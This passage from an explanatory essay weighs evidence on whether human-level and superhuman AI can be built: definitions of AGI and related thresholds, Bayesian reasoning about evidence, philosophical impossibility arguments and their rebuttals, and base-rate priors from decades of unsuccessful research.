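# Evidence on whether human-level and superhuman AI can be built, and how much expert forecasts should count

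## What does it mean to say that advanced AI is feasible, and what counts as evidence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or diagnosing a disease. Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines in 1950, and many of the largest AI companies now aim to build human-level AI within the next decade. Researchers disagree about whether human-level AI can be built, whether current methods lead to it, and when it might arrive, partly because they use the same terms to mean different things.

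Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next fragment of text well. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and further adjustments make successful behavior more likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in this process. Developers can buy more of it, and much of the case for current methods rests on how models perform when trained with more compute.

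A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions scored by the share answered correctly. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them. A forecast is a probability for a statement that will turn out true or false, usually by some date. "Human-level AI is a decade or two away" barely qualifies as a forecast, because it gives no probability and nobody could mark it right or wrong without first agreeing on what human-level AI is.

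### Possible, reachable, and by when

"Feasible" can mean at least three things. An ability is feasible in principle if no law of nature or mathematics prevents a machine from having it. It is feasible with current methods if developers can reach it by extending what they do today (large neural networks, more training compute, reinforcement learning) without a new fundamental idea. "Feasible" can also mean that a machine with the ability will exist by a given year.

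Logic connects these claims only loosely. Any machine that exists in 2040 must be possible in principle, so it is inconsistent to give the dated claim a higher probability than the claim about principle. But neither the claim about current methods nor the dated claim implies the other. Somebody may invent a new method in time, or current methods may be good enough while a war, a chip shortage or a legal ban stops the work. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, but they allow that progress under the current paradigm may hit its limits by the end of this decade. These views are compatible because whether AI can surpass human intelligence is a separate question from whether current methods are enough to get there.

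Suppose a company trains a model with ten times the compute of its predecessor, and the new model does no better on problems unlike anything in its training data. Confidence that current methods will reach human level should fall, perhaps a lot. Confidence that human-level AI will arrive by a date such as 2035 should fall less, because somebody may still find another route. Confidence that such a machine is possible in principle should hardly change, because that claim covers every design and the result concerns only one.

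Whether a machine can be built is also a separate question from whether people use it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a poll of researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences, included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The organisers counted a single task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, get a machine to do it within a year. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report whose prose language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

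### Which humans, which work, at what price

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability with a test for whether a system has reached it. "Human level" is not yet a capability threshold, because it leaves open which humans the system must match, on which work, and at what price.

AI Impacts uses two thresholds. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two thresholds are nearly equivalent if read literally, but researchers give much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI.

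The labels are also used inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the phrase "could be built" is plainly about capability. They define HLMI using an older wording from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which requires only that machines carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than every task. Anyone comparing two HLMI dates should check which definition each one is based on.

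Organisations define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI* sets the threshold at median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects such definitions, cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. If the reports are accurate, that test depends on commercial success as well as on what the systems can do.

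The most exact definition comes from the expert panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Institute asks whether a majority of panelists will agree that such a system exists, so the panel's judgment settles the question.

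This definition leaves out physical labour, so a world without capable robots could have AGI in the Institute's sense and still be far from HLMI. Its cost condition is looser than HLMI's, which requires the machine to be cheaper than the worker. It uses professionals' performance in 2025 as the comparison, so the bar does not rise as people get better tools. The words "commercially available" also make deployment a small part of the definition, since a system that never left its laboratory would not count.

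"Superhuman AI" can mean a system that outperforms everyone at a particular task, or one that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. Many writers call the broader kind "superintelligence" or ASI. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues that grades a system by the share of people it outperforms: more than 50% is competent, more than 90% is expert, and more than 99% is virtuoso. A system that outperforms everyone is superhuman. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else.

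Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar. Their ASI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. AI Impacts asks about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions", which it explains as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. By that definition, a machine no more capable than a good professional would qualify if it cost almost nothing to run.

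### Evidence as a ratio

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable it is, by dividing the first probability by the second. "Likelihood" here means how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data, not how likely the hypothesis is. *Bayes' Theorem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the term as an unfortunate choice.

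The arithmetic is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true set against the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the observation. Bayes' theorem gives P(H|E), the probability of the claim once the observation is in, as P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). The same formula holds for the claim's negation, and dividing one by the other makes P(E) cancel:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

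In words, the posterior odds (after the observation) equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds (before it).

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the claim that current methods will reach HLMI, which is odds of 1 to 4. They then learn of a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds become 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 possible worlds that fit everything this person knows, the claim is true in 20 and false in 80. The result appears in 60% of the worlds where the claim is true (12) and 20% of those where it is false (16). The claim is therefore true in 12 of the 28 worlds with the result, or 43%. The result is good evidence because it is three times as likely if the claim is true, but this person still thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

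A laboratory can find the ratio for a medical test by counting patients. There are no past AGI projects to count, so the ratio is a judgement, and competent people may disagree about it. The claim could also be false in several ways. Current methods might fall short because good training text runs out, or because networks trained on it never learn to plan, and these failures would show different signs along the way. Evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, so how strongly it supports the claim depends on which competitors a person has in mind.

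Two independent results that each triple the odds would raise the person's probability from 20% to 69%. But two high scores by the same model on similar tests are closer to one result seen twice, so multiplying by both ratios in full counts much of the same evidence twice.

The formula also explains why a lot of AI news should change few minds. In the dispute over whether current methods suffice, both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, as Sarma and colleagues note. If each side gave a 95% chance to a higher score next year, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing that score leaves the sceptic at 20% and the enthusiast at 80%. Evidence on whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long, multi-step problems could distinguish the two views. A rise much faster than the sceptics had predicted would be a different observation, with its own ratio.

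A surprising event is evidence about whether advanced AI is feasible only if enthusiasts and sceptics gave it different probabilities. An event that both gave a 1% chance doesn't change the odds that the enthusiasts are right, while one that enthusiasts gave 2% and sceptics 0.2% multiplies those odds by ten.

### Evidence that has not arrived

Failing to find a result must lower confidence if finding it would have raised confidence. In the 100 worlds, the result is missing from 8 of the 20 true ones and 64 of the 80 false ones, so someone who looked for it and did not find it should drop from 20% to 8 out of 72, or about 11%.

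If the predicted result doesn't appear, the person's confidence in the claim falls further the more strongly the claim predicted it. Suppose the result had a 90% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Its absence then lowers the person's confidence from 20% to about 3%. If the chances were 3% and 1%, the ratio would still be threefold, but absence would lower confidence only to 19.7%, because the result was unlikely either way.

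Before looking, the person's probability had a 28% chance of rising to 43% and a 72% chance of falling to 11%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 20%, which is where they started. This holds for any numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the rule as P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E). In words, today's probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities one might hold after looking.

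An observation supports a claim only if the opposite observation would count against it. In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described judges who broke this rule. They took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. Skeptics of AI make the same mistake when they take a machine's failure at a task as evidence that machines cannot think, but its success as evidence that the task never needed thought. Enthusiasts make it when they take a strong model as confirmation that AGI is near, but a weak one as evidence only that the developers were holding back.

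The rule requires only that a coherent person's expected change in confidence, averaged over both outcomes, be zero. The person can still predict which way they will probably move, although people often restate the rule as "you can never predict which way you will move". In the example, the person should be 72% confident of moving down. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. This reader will almost certainly gain one point of confidence, and has a small chance of losing 99.

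The rule still implies that nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their probability later doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its growing tenfold. If a person at 10% thought it more likely than not that they would later be at 20% or higher, those cases alone would bring the average of their possible future probabilities above 10%. The other cases couldn't bring it back down, because probabilities can't be negative.

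Carlsmith applied this check to fear of AI catastrophe, but it works equally well on feasibility. Someone might give current methods a 10% chance of reaching human level, but say they would raise that to 80% if a model completed a year-long research project unaided, and that they see a one-in-four chance of such a model. A quarter of 80% is 20%, so their estimate should already be at least 20%, unless they don't believe one of the numbers they gave.

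The probability that something will happen by a given date usually falls as time passes, simply because less time remains. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in each of the next ten years, provided it has not arrived before. Their probability for the whole decade is about 40%. After one year without it, nine years remain and the probability is 37%. That three-point fall was 95% likely from the start, and the 5% chance of a jump to 100% balances it. The year without human-level AI is almost no evidence about whether it is possible in principle.

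## Is there a good argument that human-level AI is impossible?

Philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have offered several arguments that no machine could match human intelligence. None of these arguments shows this, though some raise problems that current methods may not overcome.

The simplest argument that human-level AI is possible is that brains exist. A brain is a physical object, and it can learn languages, prove theorems and run companies. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, an essay on the chances of AI research succeeding, calls the brain an existence proof of a generally intelligent system and adds that most experts think AGI is feasible. It concedes in a footnote that general intelligence without biology might still be impossible. This is right, because the brain proves that matter can be generally intelligent, but not that a computer can be,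 or that engineers could ever build such a computer.

### The arguments from emulation and evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to close that gap. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he measured intelligence purely by behaviour. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
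3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long, and that emulating it would produce AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless something such as a war or a ban stops people from using that capacity. He defines a machine as a system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, which seems true of every other organ. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He expects this to become possible because, he claims, computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes.

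Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denies the first because he thinks humans are more sophisticated than any machine. A dualist who thinks a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways nobody could copy would also deny it. Chalmers sees little evidence for dualism of this kind but does not consider the matter settled. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus deny the second premise, and the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block deny the third. In a commentary on Chalmers's paper, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply*, guessing that a century would be enough to simulate individual cells and their connections well, with another century for whatever remained inside the neurons and a third for the body and its surroundings.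 He admitted that these estimates were not science.

An emulation of a small animal's nervous system would make the second premise look stronger if it reproduced behaviour that its builders had not used in making it. If it failed despite a complete wiring map and good data on each cell, Plotnitsky's objection would look stronger.

According to the argument from evolution, people can build human-level intelligence before long because evolution has already produced it, and engineers should work faster than evolution because they have foresight. Plotnitsky objects that the history of life may be too complex to repeat. Chalmers answers that nobody needs to repeat it, because any similar process that produces intelligence would be enough.

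Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a harder objection to the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will find that evolution produced them, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. The fact that we evolved may therefore be almost no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Chalmers has some sympathy for the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist and would answer the objection. Octopuses are better evidence because their intelligence evolved separately from ours, and we would exist whether or not it had. Chalmers still concluded that the evolutionary argument should play only a secondary role.

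Both arguments are about whether human-level AI is possible in principle, and neither has much to do with large language models. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than half.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules of proof so explicit that a machine could check every step. He showed how to construct, for any formal system F that can express basic arithmetic, a statement about numbers, G. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then G is true but F cannot prove it.

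Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A computer that prints out mathematical truths is equivalent to some formal system F. A mathematician can study F, construct its G and see that G is true, but the computer cannot prove it. The same is true of every computer, so no computer is equal to the mathematician. Penrose defended a version of the argument and concluded that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

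The trouble is in the step where the mathematician sees that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a machine running F can normally prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Perhaps they can know this when F is just a few axioms about whole numbers. But Lucas's F has to capture everything a human mathematician could ever establish, so it might be as long and untidy as a full description of a brain. Nobody has a way of seeing that such a system contains no contradiction.

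Mathematicians also sometimes misjudge whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be basic truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Such mistakes are roughly what one should expect if mathematicians are machines. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so a mathematician who was a consistent machine could not prove their own consistency either. Lucas's argument requires an insight that anyone who thinks humans are machines would deny humans have.

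Chalmers points out that even if Penrose's argument were sound, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain, because Penrose still treats the brain as a mechanical system. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied that ordinary computers could never create a machine of a higher computational class than their own. According to Chalmers, the theorems Bringsjord relies on cover only what a computer can do with its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could manipulate non-computable processes in nature might use them to assemble a machine of a higher class.

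If researchers discovered that thought depends on a physical process in neurons that no algorithm can reproduce, that would strongly support Penrose's argument. Computers' successes in mathematics are much less relevant to Lucas's argument, because he never denied that a machine can prove the theorems of its own system.

### Know-how and the body

Dreyfus wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) when most AI researchers were trying to write human knowledge down as symbols and rules. He argued that skill can't be captured this way. An experienced driver responds to the road without consulting rules, and anyone who tries to write the rules down needs further rules for when to apply them. He also thought this know-how depends on having a body and on growing up among people with needs and purposes.

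This was a good argument against the methods of the time, but it is much weaker against machines in general. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus accepted the brain might be a mechanical system working below the level of symbols, as neural networks do. Developers don't program the rules of grammar into large language models. If a body and a culture also matter, developers can put the system in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain and its surroundings, though either would take more resources.

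In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a modern version of the objection. They argue that practical intelligence works unconsciously and that suitable training data for it could never exist. Written text does leave out most of a carpenter's manual skill, but a robot can collect its own data by trial and error, much as an apprentice does. Landgrebe and Smith don't explain why that could never be enough.

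If robots learned by practice and then worked as well as people do in unfamiliar kitchens and building sites, that would refute this objection. The objection would be stronger if machines overtook people at desk work but then kept failing at physical work for decades.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which never settle into equilibrium and keep changing the rules of their own behaviour. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program will reproduce what people do.

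The formal part of the argument uses ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same averages as looking across many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going will win about as often as they lose, and each pair of one win and one loss multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This is a loss of about 5% a round, so almost every player eventually goes broke.

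Machine learning also relies on averages, because training reduces a model's average error on past examples. A low error on those examples guarantees a low error on later ones only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing new distributions, so the guarantee never holds.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a system without one may still work. They also conflate non-ergodicity with a changing distribution. In Peters's gamble the odds never change, and a program that learned them from past rounds could calculate both averages correctly. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is more regular than real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on the changing distribution, and they need a reason why people can cope with it and machines cannot. They say that the brain responds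 adequately to new situations without preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But they are also strict materialists, so on their view some physical process in the brain copes with novelty, and they don't show that an artificial process couldn't.

The usual reply to them is that the brain is physical and computers can simulate physics. The strongest version relies on the physicist David Deutsch's conjecture that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the conjecture is unproven, and that applying it to a brain would require the equations and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. Both are fair objections to copying a brain particle by particle. They are weaker objections to Chalmers's second premise, which requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. Two people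 can both be intelligent even though their particles are arranged differently.

They also object that a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of an unpredictable system and wouldn't predict the open world around it. This seems to me their weakest answer, because a human being is also one path of an unpredictable system and can't predict the open world either. A simulation that did what one competent person does would already be human-level AI.

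Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They accept that simulating a brain might be possible in principle, but claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models, so the dispute is about what engineers can achieve. To their credit, they make a testable prediction that machines will not cope with tasks that evaluators keep renewing, hold back from training and stop developers from optimising for. Sustained human-level performance on such tasks would count heavily against their thesis. Continued failure would support it, but would equally support the more modest view that current methods are inadequate.

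### Learning human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that building human-level AI is infeasible in practice. They accept that it is possible in principle, because they accept that thinking is a form of computation. But they argue that the search for such an AI is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow astronomically as the situations it must handle become more complex.

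They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data on what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia's task is to find a program, no larger than a given size, that acts like a human slightly more often than chance would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things a person might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, grows, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia only needs to succeed with a probability that is not negligible.

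The proof starts from a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. A solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and must say which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. The solver could run that method on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on fresh ones, repeating this several times. If the best program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists, and otherwise none does. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

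The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including distributions that nobody could learn, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to hide its input. Dr. Ingenia's data come from people. A method that learns human behaviour well may fail on those other distributions. If it does, the solver can't use it for Perfect-vs-Chance, so there is no contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

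The same proof would also rule out learning to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection, which neural networks have already done. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet". Guerzhoy adds that the proof would work equally well for telling dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; for example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess. Learning methods also have built-in tendencies that suit some structures better than others, and these can make a problem manageable when a blind search would be hopeless.

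A defender of the proof might reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as the worst cases. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and write down their intermediate steps, and data that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. He claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the computational limit they rely on, also uses the proof as an example of a flawed argument.

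Even a repaired proof would apply only to learning from samples of human behaviour, so it would not rule out emulating a brain from scans. A system can also match people's results without acting like them. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman at Go while making moves that surprised professional players.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that rigorous tests will always expose large differences between AI and people, and that anyone who finds their AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Used as a general rule, this would make every success count as evidence of a weak test, the same mistake the witch judges made. It becomes a fair prediction if both sides agree on the tests beforehand. It would be better to watch the resources needed for each improvement. If their theorem applied, we would expect those resources to explode as situations become more complex, so a long run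 of improvement with manageable resources would count against the theorem applying.

### The Chinese room

Searle's 1980 argument, probably the most famous objection to AI, does not count against human-level AI as most forecasters define it. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker would find perfectly good, but still understands no Chinese. Since a computer only follows rules of this sort, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

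Searle's story assumes that the answers are good, so it can't show that a machine is unable to give good answers, and nothing a machine does could count for or against it. Block's objection is also about what goes on inside a mind. If either of them is right, a machine might still qualify as HLMI while understanding nothing. Chalmers thinks the objection fails, but he also sets it aside because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

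### Could human level be a ceiling?

Machines might reach human level and get no further if humans are close to the highest possible intelligence, or if people can build their equals but not their superiors. Chalmers considers both possibilities unlikely. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly recently, and it would be a strange coincidence if it had stopped just at the limit.

A ceiling at human level is easiest to imagine for brain emulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But an emulation could still exceed the original in other ways. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Training a surgeon takes many years, and each new surgeon has to start from the beginning, but engineers can copy a trained program, with everything it has learned, onto as many machines as they can afford. They can also add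 memory and processors, whereas the skull limits the size of a human brain. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its ideas were no better than theirs, it would be far beyond any human or human organisation.

According to the best counter-arguments, people are often held back by missing data and slow experiments rather than by a lack of thinking. A system trained on human writing has only what people wrote down, and no amount of thought will supply a measurement that nobody has made. Experiments also take time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six spent on thinking and four on waiting for trial results. A researcher who thought infinitely fast would still need four years, so the project would go only two and a half times faster. More copies of the AI could run more trials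 at once, but they couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

Prediction is limited in chaotic systems such as the weather, where small errors in the first measurements grow exponentially. If the errors double every two days, measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a week, because errors grow tenfold in about 3.3 doublings. The unpredictability that Landgrebe and Smith describe is a much better argument for limits on prediction than against human-level AI.

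These limits apply to people too, so they are a reason to think machines may not get very far ahead of us in some fields, but not a reason to expect them to stop at our level. They also matter much less where a computer can check its own work. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, or test a proof line by line, without waiting for results from the outside world.

Another worry is that cleverer machines might not keep building still cleverer ones. The assumption that they would, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, progress would level off about 21% above where it started. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but doubts that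 they set in so early. He argues that small differences in ability between people can make large differences to what they design, and gives Alan Turing and the computer as an example.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the idea by saying that if better teachers can train still better teachers, schools should already be heading for a "teaching explosion". Chalmers took the comparison seriously and suggested that the brain's limited capacity may hold pupils back, however good the teacher. Developers can enlarge an artificial system, which may be an important difference. Programs can already beat every human at Go, so human ability is not the limit on that task. A ceiling on broad ability is harder to test for, but if AI systems came to do much of the work of designing their successors, the size of the gains from one generation to the next would be direct evidence on the proportionality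 thesis.

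## What do seventy years without success, and comparisons with the brain, tell us?

AI researchers have been trying to build human-level machines since 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. They have not succeeded, but something can be possible for centuries before anyone builds it. Forecasters can use this record to set a starting probability of success in the next decade without judging how good current systems are. They can also base a starting probability on estimates of how much computation a brain performs.

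### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it rose on each of the past N days. He assumed that, before counting any sunrises, every daily chance of a sunrise from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without.

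After 70 years without human-level AI, the same rule gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year and about a 12% chance in the next ten years.

Davidson (2021) rejects this calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Some of them expected quick success, but ambitious research projects almost never go that fast, and anyone who starts out so optimistic will still be too optimistic after decades of failure. The rule also gives different answers for different units of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure from 91% to 99%, and counting in two-year steps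 lowers it to 83%.

### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps Laplace's idea of repeated trials but chooses four inputs himself. The first-trial probability, ftp, is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly a person holds that estimate, so failures change it faster when v is lower. The start date is when failures begin to count. The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research.

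An ftp of 1/300 with v = 1 is like having already seen 300 imaginary trials, one of them successful. Real failures then add to the total. After n of them, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (1/ftp + n/v)

If each year since 1956 counts as one trial, 70 failures lower the annual chance of AGI from 1/300 to 1/370. The chance of ten more failures is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379, or 97.4%, so the chance of AGI within ten years is about 2.6%.

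| First-trial probability | Chance per year after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure are only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Someone who started with a 1/300 chance of AGI per year should have expected an 81% chance of seeing none by now, so its absence lowers their yearly estimate by only about a fifth. Davidson concludes that the failures alone can't justify giving AGI much less than a 5% chance over about 15 years. Anyone who gives it such a low chance must think that researchers in 1956 should already have expected the work to take hundreds or thousands of years.

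The record is even weaker evidence about whether AGI is possible in principle. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought there was a 10% chance that AGI was impossible. Failure to date was certain if AGI is impossible and 81% likely if it is possible, so their estimate should have risen to about 12%.

The other inputs matter less when ftp is low. Halving v to 0.5 lowers the ten-year figure from 2.6% to 2.2%. Davidson also tries counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since the first cities. This lowers the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 from 4.2% to about 3% if each year is weighted by how much technology progressed in it. Weighting every year equally would lower the chance to 0.2%, but very little technology changed in a typical year of the Bronze Age.

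### Where the 1/300 comes from

The result depends almost entirely on ftp, which Davidson estimates by comparing AGI with other kinds of project. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. He cautiously gives a project of this type a 25% chance of success in its first century, which corresponds to an ftp of 1/300.

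Other comparisons set rough limits on the first-trial probability (ftp). If history contains two developments that changed work and society as much as AGI might, ftp should be below about 1/130. AI Impacts found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. Davidson says the data on conjectures are his best but also his least relevant, since building AGI may be nothing like proving a theorem. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for ftp.

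The list of 11 successes is a weak basis for an estimate. People remember the projects that worked, and nobody has counted the comparable ones that failed or that researchers gave up. Davidson lowers his estimate to allow for this, but without the count he has to guess by how much. He also defines his category as "ambitious but feasible" technology, so he assumes from the start that AGI is possible. A category that included the alchemists' attempts to turn lead into gold would give a lower figure.

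The comparisons with past technologies are also too vague to reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. A slightly harder threshold would leave the list of technologies, and so the answer, about the same. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Dividing 1/300 by three gives a ten-year chance of 1%, and multiplying it by three gives 5.6%.

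Another objection is that the chance of success can't have been highest in 1956, when researchers had only just started. Perhaps AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, which would have made early success almost impossible. Davidson modelled this while keeping the chance of success within the first century the same. His estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to the later ones.

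The result is very different if someone knows which breakthroughs are missing. Suppose there are three, they are independent, and each has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. The chance of getting all three by then is 0.8%. A sceptic who can name abilities that AI still lacks, and explain why progress on one wouldn't help with the others, has a much better argument than one who points to seventy years of failure. Independence is the harder claim to defend, because a single advance in training methods can improve many abilities at once.

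### Counting computation instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and machines than a year in 1960 did, so Davidson also tries counting each 1% rise in the largest system's training compute as one trial. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much compute AGI would take, so a doubling should count the same whether the starting point is small or large.

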